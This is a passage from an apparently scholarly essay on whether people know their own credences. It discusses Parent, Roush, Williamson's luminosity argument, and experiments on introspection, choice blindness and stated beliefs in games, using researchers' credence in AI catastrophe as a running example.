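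It is also unclear why she should change her credence in the claim. If it is 0.95 and the average is 0.905, her attitudes conflict, but she could remove the conflict by reconsidering what her credence is. If she instead lowers it to 0.905, she will have a credence that she is certain she does not have, since she allowed only 0.95 and 0.5 as possibilities.

Hume's worry is harder to dismiss, because he doubted whether his confidence was justified, not how high it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She may know exactly how confident she is and still think she should be less confident. Self-Respect seems wrong for her, because given that she is 95% confident after a sleepless night, an embolism is probably less than 95% likely. She should reduce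 her confidence until she no longer thinks it too high, even if she was certain of her original credence.

### Certainty from an unreflective remark

Some philosophers have avoided the problem by rejecting higher-order credences. Parent argues that this is incompatible with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that someone who is certain that the objective chance of an event is n should normally have a credence of n in it. His own solution, which he regards as partial, describes circumstances in which a person has reason to be certain of her credence.

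Suppose a woman hears herself say "The probability of rain is 0.7" without having reflected on it. Parent holds that, as a matter of psychological law, such a "reflex-like" utterance expresses the speaker's judgement. If she is rational, the Principal Principle requires her credence in rain to be 0.7. Hearing the remark therefore gives her a reason to be certain that her credence is 0.7. Andreotta and Winokur, in *Thinking Through Transparency*, count this as a transparency method because she doesn't have to introspect the credence.

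Parent developed this approach in an earlier book, *Self-Reflection for the Opaque Mind* (2016), about how people can reflect on their thoughts even though they often misread them. He accepts psychological evidence that people are ignorant even of why they bought one pair of stockings and not another. He therefore needs a source of self-knowledge that such mistakes do not undermine, and it is reasonable to look for one in remarks people make before they have had time to interpret themselves.

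But a remark is unlikely to justify certainty about one's own credence. Someone with a credence of 1 that her credence in rain is 0.7 should be willing to bet her house on it to win a penny. For her remark to justify this, she would have to be certain that she spoke without reflecting and that such remarks always express the speaker's judgement. Both are empirical claims that she could be wrong about, especially if she is repeating a figure her colleagues often use.

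The assumption that the person is rational causes more trouble. The roulette gambler may say without hesitation that red is no more likely than before, and still be more confident that red will come up. He can use the Principal Principle to work out what his credence should be, but he wants to know what it is. He could rule out a mismatch between the two if he knew that his credence in red followed his judgement about the wheel, but he would already have to know something about his credence to know that.

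A rational person's credence can differ from the chance she judges most likely. Suppose she is 80% sure that a coin is fair, and thinks that if it isn't, its chance of landing heads is 0.9. Her credence in heads should be (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.58, although she might well say, without thinking, that the probability is 0.5.

Gertler's worry that answering a question can change what a person thinks also applies to unreflective remarks, though probably less than to considered answers, since the speaker has had no time to think of new reasons. An unreflective remark may be some of the best evidence a speaker can get about her own credence, but it doesn't justify certainty.

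### Whether a rational person must know her credences

Many philosophers think that a rational person must mostly know what she believes. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that the probability axioms impose no such requirement. Like Ramsey, she takes a degree of belief to be a disposition to act, and people are often wrong about their dispositions, as when someone sincerely says "I would never do that" and then does it. On this view, a person's higher-order credence shows in how she would bet on her own future bets, and she can lose such a bet by betting differently than she expected.

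The usual argument that a person must know her own credences tries to show that she would otherwise accept bets she is bound to lose. Soshichi Uchii published a version in 1973. Suppose a researcher's credence in catastrophe is 0.1, but she is only 80% sure that it is. She should be willing to sell, for 80 cents, a bet that pays the buyer a dollar if her credence is 0.1. Since it is 0.1, she has to pay the dollar and loses 20 cents. If instead she were certain that her credence was 0.1 when it was really 0.3, she would pay a dollar for the same bet and get nothing back.

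Roush replies that this reasoning would also make it irrational to be unsure about a coin that has already landed. Suppose the coin landed heads but is still under someone's hand, and a woman who is 80% sure of heads sells a bet on heads for 80 cents. She will lose 20 cents, but only because she doesn't know how the coin landed. To show that she is irrational, a critic has to find bets on which she would lose however it had landed. The researcher's credence could likewise have been different from what it is, and for all she knows, it is different.

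Defenders of the argument usually consider only situations in which a person has her actual credences, because those credences determine which bets she will accept. Roush answers that the researcher's price for a bet about her credence depends on her higher-order credence, so defenders should hold the higher-order credence fixed. If they also hold her credence in catastrophe fixed, they assume that she could not have been wrong about it. Roush's answer seems right, since the betting test is meant to separate irrationality from ignorance.

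Another argument uses Self-Respect. If someone is certain that her credence is x and has the conditional credence that Self-Respect requires, the probability axioms imply that her credence is x. So if rationality required Self-Respect, it would also rule out being certain but wrong about one's own credence.

The case for Self-Respect also relies on bets. Suppose a woman's credence in heads is 0.7, conditional on her credence in heads being 0.5. She will pay 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads and is called off if her credence isn't 0.5. But if it is 0.5, she will also sell an ordinary dollar bet on heads for 50 cents, so she loses 20 cents whichever way the coin lands. If her credence isn't 0.5, a bookmaker can still make a little money from a side bet on what it is.

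Roush finds a way to avoid certain loss without Self-Respect. The woman can treat the fact that she has a particular credence as irrelevant to whether the coin will land heads. Her credence in heads, given that her credence is 0.5, then equals her actual credence in heads. If that is 0.7, she will pay 70 cents for the conditional bet, but the bet is called off because her credence isn't 0.5, and she isn't willing to sell at 50 cents. If it is 0.5, she won't pay 70 cents for the conditional bet. Roush calls this rule No Gratuitous Interference, and it protects people from certain loss however wrong they are about their credences.

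The rule also stops the erosion that Parent describes. If a woman with a credence of 0.95 follows it, her credence in the claim is 0.95 whether she supposes that her credence is 0.95 or 0.5. The sum is now (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.95. This makes sense because whether the claim is true doesn't normally depend on how confident she is. The rule applies only if she has no view about how well her credences track the truth. The sleepless doctor has such a view, so she can't use the rule to avoid Hume's worry.

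Roush thinks that uncertainty about one's own beliefs can even be useful. Imagine a manager who is choosing between job candidates and may have an unconscious belief that women are less competent. If she is certain that she has no such bias, she will take no precautions. If she is unsure, she will have someone remove the names from the applications. Roush assigns illustrative payoffs, with larger stakes on hiring well than on being right about oneself:

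| | She is unbiased | She is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that she is unbiased | 3 + 1 = 4 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Unsure | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The first number in each sum is for the hiring decision, and the second is for being right or wrong about herself. Being certain can lead to the best possible outcome or the worst. With these payoffs, being unsure is better on average if she has more than a one in three chance of being biased.

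### A credence that drifts past 0.3

Roush argues that people may rationally fail to know their credences. They might still always be *able* to know them, if only they paid enough attention. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that this is false of almost every mental state. He calls a state luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that she is. (As Andreotta and Winokur note, most philosophers who defend the transparency method don't claim that beliefs are luminous.)

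Williamson's example is a person who feels freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one moment to the next. The argument works the same way for credences. Suppose that over a month of reading, a researcher's credence in AI catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in 4,000 steps of 0.0001, each too small for her to notice. Throughout the month, she considers as carefully as she can whether her credence is at least 0.3, and she knows that it is whenever she is in a position to know.

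After 2,000 steps her credence reaches 0.3. If having a credence of at least 0.3 is luminous, she now knows that hers is at least 0.3. But one step earlier it was 0.2999, and she could not tell the difference. If she now believes that it is at least 0.3, she would presumably have believed the same then, and been wrong. Williamson holds that knowledge requires safety from error, so a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge. She is therefore not in a position to know that her credence is at least 0.3, even though it is and she is doing everything she can to find out.

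This resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap. But as Schwarz points out, Williamson's argument still works if we give its vague terms sharp boundaries, and "at least 0.3" already has a sharp boundary.

*Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) disputes the step from safety to ignorance. Safety rules out false *belief* in similar situations. If the researcher starts to believe that her credence is at least 0.3 exactly when it reaches 0.3, she had no false belief at 0.2999, so her new belief may be safe. Williamson could assume that an unnoticeable step never changes what she believes, but that would turn his argument into the puzzle of the heap. At the end of the month, when her credence is 0.5, she believes it is at least 0.3, so, working backwards, she would also have to have believed this when it was 0.1.

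If a person detected her credence the way she detects the temperature outside, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for her belief about it to change exactly when the credence did. But on a constitutive account, a mental state and the belief that one is in it are not separate in this way. Berker objects that Williamson can't simply assume that all such accounts are false, because they are usually why people think mental states are luminous.

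Williamson has a version of the argument that is meant to work even against constitutive accounts. One step before her credence reaches 0.3, the researcher is already almost as confident that it has reached 0.3 as she will be one step later, and that earlier confidence is misplaced. He concludes that her later belief isn't reliable enough to be knowledge. In reply, Berker imagines a person whose confidence that she feels cold falls exactly in step with how cold she feels, and drops below the level needed for belief just as she stops feeling cold. It seems absurd to call her unreliable. He compares her to a light built to turn red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour instantly, but people could sensibly rely on one that changed gradually.

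Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, replies that a belief is safe only if there is no similar situation, even one that never happens, in which the person holds it falsely. A belief that stops at the right moment can still fail this condition. She argues that human beliefs depend on dispositions that are not so finely tuned, so someone who stopped believing she was cold exactly when she stopped being cold could easily have believed it a moment longer. Whether people are luminous therefore depends partly on how finely tuned their dispositions are.

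Her reply is even more plausible for credences than for feelings. If Dogramaci is right that people can't honestly report exact credences, it is hard to believe that a person's sense of their own confidence changes at exactly 0.3. An equally rough constitutive link would not prevent mistakes just below 0.3.

Berker had anticipated a reply like Srinivasan's. If a person could always have gone on believing that she was cold when she was very slightly warmer, he argues, then repeating the step leads to a possible person who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. He doubts that there could be such a person. But for credences, the same reasoning leads only to someone who has a credence of 0.1 and believes that it is at least 0.3, which is plausible. Roush describes a racketeer's wife who sincerely tells a detective that her husband is just a businessman,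 though deep down she does not believe it. If she can be that wrong about her own belief, a researcher can surely be wrong by 0.2 about their own credence in a claim about AI.

### How much rough knowledge is left

Berker points out that even if Williamson is right about knowledge, a person may always be in a position to have a *justified* belief about her state. Someone can be justified in believing that a book is on her desk at home even if a burglar has taken it without her knowing. Likewise, if the researcher's credence is 0.2999, she might still have good reason to believe that it is at least 0.3.

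The argument also does not prevent her from knowing that her credence is at least 0.3 when it is well above that. If it is 0.5, a slightly lower credence would still be above 0.3, so her belief would still be true. Suppose she could easily be wrong by up to 0.05 but not by more. She could then know that her credence was at least 0.3 whenever it was at least 0.35. When it was 0.1, she could know that it was between 0.05 and 0.15. But she could not always know *whether* it was in that range, because she would face the same problem near its edges.

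Williamson's argument requires some margin of error but doesn't establish how large it is. If it is 0.01, someone with a credence of 0.1 can know that her credence is between 0.09 and 0.11, which is precise enough for almost anyone. If it is 0.2, she can know only that her credence is no higher than 0.3. The same margin matters more when a credence is low. An error of 0.05 makes little difference to someone with a credence of 0.5, but someone with a credence of 0.06 could know only that it was between 0.01 and 0.11, and the top of that range is eleven times the bottom.

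## Experiments on how well people report their attitudes and choices

We need experiments to find out how large this margin of error is in real people. In the experiments in this section, psychologists asked people about stockings, faces, political proposals and homes to rent, and checked their answers against something the experimenters could establish independently. None of these experiments measured credences, so what they imply about credences depends on what people got wrong. Suppose a researcher says, "I've thought for years that a catastrophe is about 10% likely, because progress is so fast." She could be wrong about what she used to think and about what influenced her, and still be right about her present credence.

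### Why people chose what they chose

People readily explain their choices, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no access to the mental processes behind them. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. In a similar survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right.

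According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), psychologists who draw sceptical conclusions from the stockings experiment confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and a person could introspect only the process. For example, a shopper who handled the stockings from left to right might have chosen the last pair because it felt softest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. In citing its softness, she would have described her decision correctly and been ignorant only of its cause. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other factors may have mattered more.

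Their better argument compares people's reports about themselves with observers' guesses. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

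The women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects for intelligence and −0.31 for liking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The observers did about as well as the women on every rating, and their guesses were very similar to the women's reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. Most people correctly believe that good grades make someone seem intelligent, so a woman could report this influence accurately without introspecting.

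Critics soon replied that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-application study found clear evidence that the women had some access to how they had reached their judgements. The original correlations also used only five details and group averages, so they cannot show whether some of the women knew what had influenced them.

In the experiment closest to credences, sixty students estimated how the average student at their university would behave in three psychology experiments. The experimenters told some of them how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This information strongly influenced the estimates for some of the experiments and had no effect for others, but those students said they had relied on it to the same moderate degree each time. By analogy, a researcher who hears a colleague say "20%" before she gives her own figure may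 be unable to tell how much it influenced her. She would then be a poor judge of whether she borrowed her number, but she could still know that it is now her credence.

Nisbett and Wilson would accept this distinction. They grant that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. But some of the evidence they cite casts doubt on how well people know their emotions. In a 1967 experiment, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up when the word "shock" appeared, just before they received an electric shock, but not when they saw a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat did. Yet when asked how frightened of snakes they were,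 they did not report being any less afraid.

If being less afraid of snakes just means being readier to approach them, these people had misjudged their own fear. But someone can approach a snake while feeling as frightened as ever, so their reports may have been accurate. The same ambiguity would arise for credences. If a researcher started saving more for retirement while still reporting a 10% credence in catastrophe, a follower of Ramsey might conclude that her credence had fallen without her noticing. Someone who thinks credence is more than a disposition to act could reply that only her behaviour had changed.

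### Opinions that people forget they held

People can also be wrong about what they used to think. In a 1973 study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in groups of three to discuss it. Each group was joined by another student who was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared arguments for the opposite side.

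Most of the students who had supported busing now opposed it. The experimenters asked them to recall their original answers and warned them their recall would be checked. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along. No one said the discussion had changed their mind. Students in a control group recalled their original opinions accurately.

This gives us no reason to doubt what the students said about their new opinions. But it suggests that people are poor judges of how stable their opinions are, because they may assume they have always thought what they think now. If a researcher says her credence has been 10% for years, that is therefore weak evidence that it has. A dated record of her earlier answers would be much better evidence.

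### Explaining a choice they did not make

The shoppers in the stocking experiment knew which pair they had picked. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people would notice if someone secretly switched their choice. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, they then showed participants their choice again and asked them to explain it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to show the rejected face instead.

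Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they missed one, they usually explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, saying for example that they had chosen a woman for her dark hair. The experimenters called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no research programme had taken up. The switch removes a difficulty with the stockings experiment, because a person who explains a choice she never made cannot be describing how she made it.

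People may not care much about strangers' faces, so later experimenters moved on to politics. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), asked 140 people at a Swedish university to respond to 12 political proposals on a tablet. One was that the national government should take over running elementary schools. Participants marked their agreement on a line from 0% to 100%, and their certainty on another line. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint, so someone who had marked 80% might now see 25%.

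Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, but they accepted 52% of the altered ones. A few minutes later they answered the same questions on paper, and about a week later they did so again. The experimenters then counted how many of these later answers were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original answer:

| What happened to the answer | After a few minutes | After a week |
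|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

Half of the participants only had to read out the answers they were shown, while the rest also had to give reasons for them. When they answered again minutes later, participants who had read out and accepted an altered answer had moved about 20 points towards it, or about 29 points if they had also defended it. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

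The certainty ratings are the part of this study most relevant to credences, although they measured how sure people were of their own attitudes, not how likely they thought anything was. On average, participants had been 70% certain of the altered answers they corrected and 56% certain of those they accepted. They were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confidently held. The certainty ratings therefore helped to predict which answers people would stand by. The experimenters never altered a certainty rating, so the study did not test whether people would have defended a false one.

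Other measures of how much people cared have been less useful. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58% of their altered political answers. They were more likely to correct an answer if their original answer was extreme, but how committed they were to the attitude and how central it was to them made no difference.

People also accept altered answers about matters of fact. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants answered questions about a film they had watched, and the experimenters secretly moved some of their marks by more than half the length of the scale. Participants accepted 39% of these changes. These answers are closer to credences than preferences between faces are, because a mark on the scale shows roughly how far someone thinks a statement is true. The study doesn't show whether people who had said 10% would notice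 being told they had said 20%, because the experimenters made much larger changes than that.

### Noticing a change and saying nothing

The experimenters usually count someone as having missed a change if she says nothing about it. But a participant may notice and keep quiet, as James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected soon after the original study. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments that tested this objection. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, and a computer sometimes showed them the one they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They pointed out 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards the experimenters told them about the manipulation, showed them all the pairs and asked which choices the computer had swapped. The participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not pointed out earlier,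 and very rarely named a pair that had not been swapped.

Ten of the 41 had never mentioned a swap, and nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Several others had thought they had pressed the wrong key. The experimenters also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps that participants did not mention as well as after those they did.

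The result was much weaker in the second experiment, in which 23 people judged black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original study. Afterwards, they identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils still widened after swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later. Across both experiments, participants identified 65.5% of the swaps they had not mentioned, but the rate differed greatly between the two kinds of picture.

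Someone who identifies a swap afterwards may not have noticed it when it happened. A participant who looks at two photographs, prefers the beach and remembers explaining why she chose the forest can work out that the computer swapped them. The pupil measurements make this explanation less likely for the colour photographs, but a person's pupils could also respond to a mismatch she is unaware of. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, favour this kind of unconscious response as an explanation for their own results from Argentina. Their participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not detected the change.

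*Restoring sight in choice blindness* concedes that its results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, though people could be even more reluctant to accuse an experimenter sitting opposite them. Choice blindness seems to be real, but treating silence as a failure to notice seems to exaggerate how common it is. Silence is a particularly poor guide to whether people noticed a mistake when they have an innocent explanation for it. Someone who sees "30%" next to her name in a survey report may remember saying 10% and assume that she misread the question.

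### Accepting a false record without misjudging an attitude

A participant who really hasn't noticed the change is wrong about what she chose or answered earlier, but she may be right about what she thinks now. Some philosophers argue that she has changed her mind. On this view, she sees that she apparently opposed a proposal, thinks of reasons to oppose it and comes to oppose it. When she says that she is against it, she reports her new attitude correctly, but she doesn't know that it is new or that a trick produced it.

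Strandberg and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because many people who accepted an opinion opposite to their original one still held it a week later. People who defend choosing a face they had actually rejected also become more likely to choose it later. On this view, choice blindness shows that some attitudes are easy to change, but not that people misreport the attitudes they have.

But the participants who changed sides had not learned of the trick when they gave their later answers. Someone who wrongly remembers opposing a proposal may say she opposes it, either to be consistent or because she trusts her earlier judgement. In the second case, she is treating the record as evidence about herself, much as Carruthers thinks people treat their own inner speech.

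One way to find out whether an attitude has really changed is to tell people about the trick and ask again. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, did something close to this. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women looked, from 1 to 10. A computer then showed participants their ratings and asked them to explain ten of these, three of which it had moved by three points. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes, or 41%, and missed the other 59%. (The abstract gives 41% as the share they missed, but this contradicts the detailed results.)

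After some questionnaires, the experimenters revealed that they had altered some of the ratings, without saying which, and asked participants to recall their original answers. When a rating had been altered, participants gave the altered version in only 3% of cases and came within one point of their original rating in 84.5%. Their recall was about as accurate when they had missed the change as when they had noticed it.

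The original rating had therefore usually survived in some form. Participants may have remembered the number, or they may have judged the face again, in which case they still felt much as they had before. But the false ratings did affect recall. On average, recollections were off by about half a point for the altered ratings and about a quarter of a point for the others, with the extra error in the direction of the change.

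This 3% and the 73% in the political study measure different things. Sagana and colleagues asked people what they had said before, just after warning them not to trust the record, whereas Strandberg and colleagues asked people what they thought now, without a warning. Still, the contrast suggests that someone can defend a false answer without losing the ability to recover the true one.

The same distinction would matter for a researcher who had said 10% last year. If an interviewer told her that she had said 40%, she might believe it and give good reasons for worrying that much. This would show that she doesn't remember her answer very well. If she then said 40% herself, she might have adopted that credence, or she might only be trying to be consistent. We would learn more by telling her what she had really said and seeing whether she went back to 10%.

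People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people check whether they got what they chose partly by remembering what they did, and not only by consulting their preferences. Mistakes in either direction are therefore a poor measure of how well people know their preferences.

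### Reporting what mattered in a hundred choices

The strongest experimental evidence for accurate self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). In five studies with 1,144 people in total, they returned to Nisbett and Wilson's question of whether people know what influences their choices. Some participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real movies and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature.

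The experimenters estimated the actual weights from the choices. Someone who keeps choosing quiet homes, even small ones with poor kitchens, must be giving a lot of weight to traffic. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weights every feature by its importance and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature, and found that just 40% of participants used the full method. So some people in the older studies may have seemed ignorant of how they chose because the researchers had the wrong model of their choices.

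Morris and colleagues calculated how closely each person's reported weights matched the estimated ones. They also paid observers to look at one participant's choices and work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The average correlations were as follows:

| Choices | Participants | Participants who used more than one feature | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
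| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Movies | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Participants did much better than experts had expected. The experimenters described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Participants were less accurate in reporting their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

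Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that a person counts as aware of an influence only if her reports are more accurate than those of observers. These participants passed this test, which is essentially a test for privileged access. An obvious explanation is that they could introspect how they were choosing, but they may instead have had other private information, such as the memory of once living beside a noisy road. The experimenters tried to rule this out by checking whether observers were more accurate about people demographically similar to themselves. They were not, but two people of the same age, race and gender may have lived in very different homes.

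Participants may also have known their weights because they had chosen them. About half of those in the studies of homes used only one feature, and someone who decides at the start to always pick the biggest home can report her weights by remembering that decision. The instructions made this knowledge easier to acquire by telling participants from the beginning to pay attention to how they were choosing. People rarely pay that kind of attention as they become more or less worried about AI over several years.

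Accuracy also varied widely around the averages, from almost perfect for some participants to worse than chance for others. Participants' descriptions of how introspective they were did not predict how accurate they were. If the same is true of credences, a person's feeling that she knows her own mind is little reason to trust the credence she reports.

A high correlation does not guarantee that the reported weights are accurate either. Someone who reported every weight as half its true size would still have a correlation of 1. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between reported and estimated weights, which was 0.12 or 0.13 in the studies of homes and 0.21 for movies, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap for homes is about 6% of the scale's length. If people misjudged their credences by the same proportion, someone with a credence of 0.10 would typically report something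 like 0.04 or 0.16. This is only an illustration, since people may be better or worse at reporting credences than at reporting what they look for in a home.

To test credences in the same way, an experimenter would have to estimate them from people's choices, which is harder than estimating weights. Nora and Beth make the same choices but have different credences, so an experimenter who assumed that both women weight probabilities in the standard way would wrongly conclude that Beth had misreported her credence of 0.01 in a flood. The experimenter might avoid this mistake by fitting several models to each person's choices, as Morris and colleagues did, but would need many choices that depend on the credence in question. People make many decisions that depend on how likely they think it is to rain, but few that depend on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

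## Experiments on whether a stated probability reports a settled state

Few everyday decisions depend on a single credence, but economists can design some that do. They have people play simple games for money in which the best move depends on what the other player does, and they ask each player how likely the other is to make each move. Economists call these probabilities "beliefs", but philosophers would call them credences.

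A player who says that her opponent will probably go left, then makes a move that pays only if he goes right, has not necessarily misreported her credence. To check her report, an experimenter needs a measure of her credence that does not depend on what she says. The usual measure is her choice, but that also depends on what she wants, whether she understood the game and how carefully she played. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, describes Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's example of a Zen monk who is confident that Mount Everest stands across the valley but is indifferent to everything, so no bet would reveal his confidence. Some students in a paid experiment may care very little about winning a few euros.

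Choice can also be a very coarse measure of credence. In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) had pairs of students play a game in which one player won $3.80 if she went up and her partner went left, $0.20 if she went down and he went right, and nothing otherwise. If she considers only the current round, she should go up whenever her credence that he will go left is above 5%. An experimenter who sees her go up therefore can't tell whether that credence is 10% or 90%.

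### How often people act on what they say

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 games with three moves for each player and stated how likely their opponents were to make each move. In almost half of the games, on average, people did not make the move that was best according to their own stated probabilities. Other experimenters have found better agreement. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven studies in which between 52% and 89% of moves fitted the stated probabilities. The 89% comes from games with only two moves, where random choices would fit half the time.

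People's moves in a game may not fit the probabilities they state because they don't know their credences, or because they know them but choose carelessly. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for careless choices in their statistical model and still found a mismatch. They think people see a game differently when choosing a move than when stating a probability. According to the working-paper version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, players seem to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating probabilities. If so, a player might have one credence when she moves and another when she is asked for it, and report the second accurately.

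Rutström and Wilcox compared stated credences with inferred ones, which they estimated without asking the players. Each pair of students played the same game 36 times. The inferred credence that a partner would go left depended on how often he had already done so, with recent rounds counting for more. In the best version, it also depended on how he had reacted to similar situations. Among players who had to state a probability before every move, inferred credences predicted their moves better than stated ones did. The average correlation with going up was 0.29 for the inferred credences and 0.21 for the stated ones.

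This evidence against self-knowledge is weaker than it looks, because Rutström and Wilcox set the parameters of their model to fit the same moves they were predicting, which gave the inferred credences an advantage. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had found the opposite in 2002, with a different game and a simpler model. But Rutström and Wilcox reasonably treat both the stated and the inferred probabilities as estimates of a hidden credence, and give the player's own statement no special authority. She may be aware only of an inclination to go up, and infer from it what she must be expecting her partner to do, which is close to what Carruthers would say.

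Asking for probabilities changed how people played. In the first 12 rounds, players with the $3.80 prize chose differently if they had to state probabilities and were paid for accuracy. The model's estimate of their initial credence that their partners would go left was 0.45, compared with 0.89 for players who were not asked. In the first round, partners actually went left 35% of the time when players were asked and 40% when they were not. The 0.89 is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.29, and the effect on play had disappeared by the last 12 rounds. Still, the question seems to have made people think harder about their partners and so changed the credence it was supposed to measure.

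### Asking the same person again

Another way to study self-reports is to compare them with each other. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for an unexpected second guess, either immediately or three weeks later, with half of the people in each group. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Guessing again immediately gave a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, while guessing again after three weeks gave about a third.

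If everyone had repeated a settled estimate, the average of the two guesses would have been no better than the first. It was better, so the errors in the two guesses were partly independent. But an estimate that 30% of airports are American is not a credence of 0.3, so this experiment is relevant to credences only by analogy.

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked 110 students how likely a randomly chosen earlier player was to have made a certain move. Each student answered five times for each of six games, with other games in between. The students learned nothing about the results until the end, so they had no new information from one answer to the next. Yet the gap between a student's highest and lowest answers for the same game averaged 25 percentage points in one role and 21 in the other. Removing steady trends, which may reflect students gradually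 changing their minds as they thought about the games, only reduced the gaps to 21 and 18 points.

Wolff and Folli showed participants four boxes with labels such as "1, x, 3, 4" and paid them €7 if they picked a different box from the one an earlier participant had picked. The best choice was therefore the box they thought the earlier participant was least likely to have picked. After choosing, they stated a probability for each box, waited seven seconds and stated the probabilities again. Fifty-eight people played six rounds each, and in 149 of the 348 rounds (43%), the box with the lowest probability was not the same in both answers. Thirty people changed it in at least half of their rounds.

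These changes may have been small, since a shift of a single point can change which box is lower when someone gives two boxes 22% and 23%. Wolff and Folli also introduced the second question by saying that they were interested in whether estimates change over time. They accept that this could have increased the number of changes but doubt that it explains which people made them. People whose choice of box had fitted their first answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same least likely box again.

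### Does the credence vary, or only the report?

A student who says 40% and then 62% might have had a steady credence of about 50% and reported it badly.

Friedman and Ward tested this by looking at what each student did after each answer. When a student stated a higher probability than she usually did for that game, she was also more likely to make the move it favoured, which should not have happened if only the reports varied. In one of the two roles, a rise of one percentage point in the stated probability went with a change of 0.4 to 1 percentage point in the chance of making a particular move. This was true even among answers that were all well to one side of 50% and so favoured the same move. Friedman and Ward conclude that the credences themselves varied, and they maintain this in the latest version of the paper (2025). By their estimate, variation in credences mattered about as much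 as erratic choice in explaining the moves.

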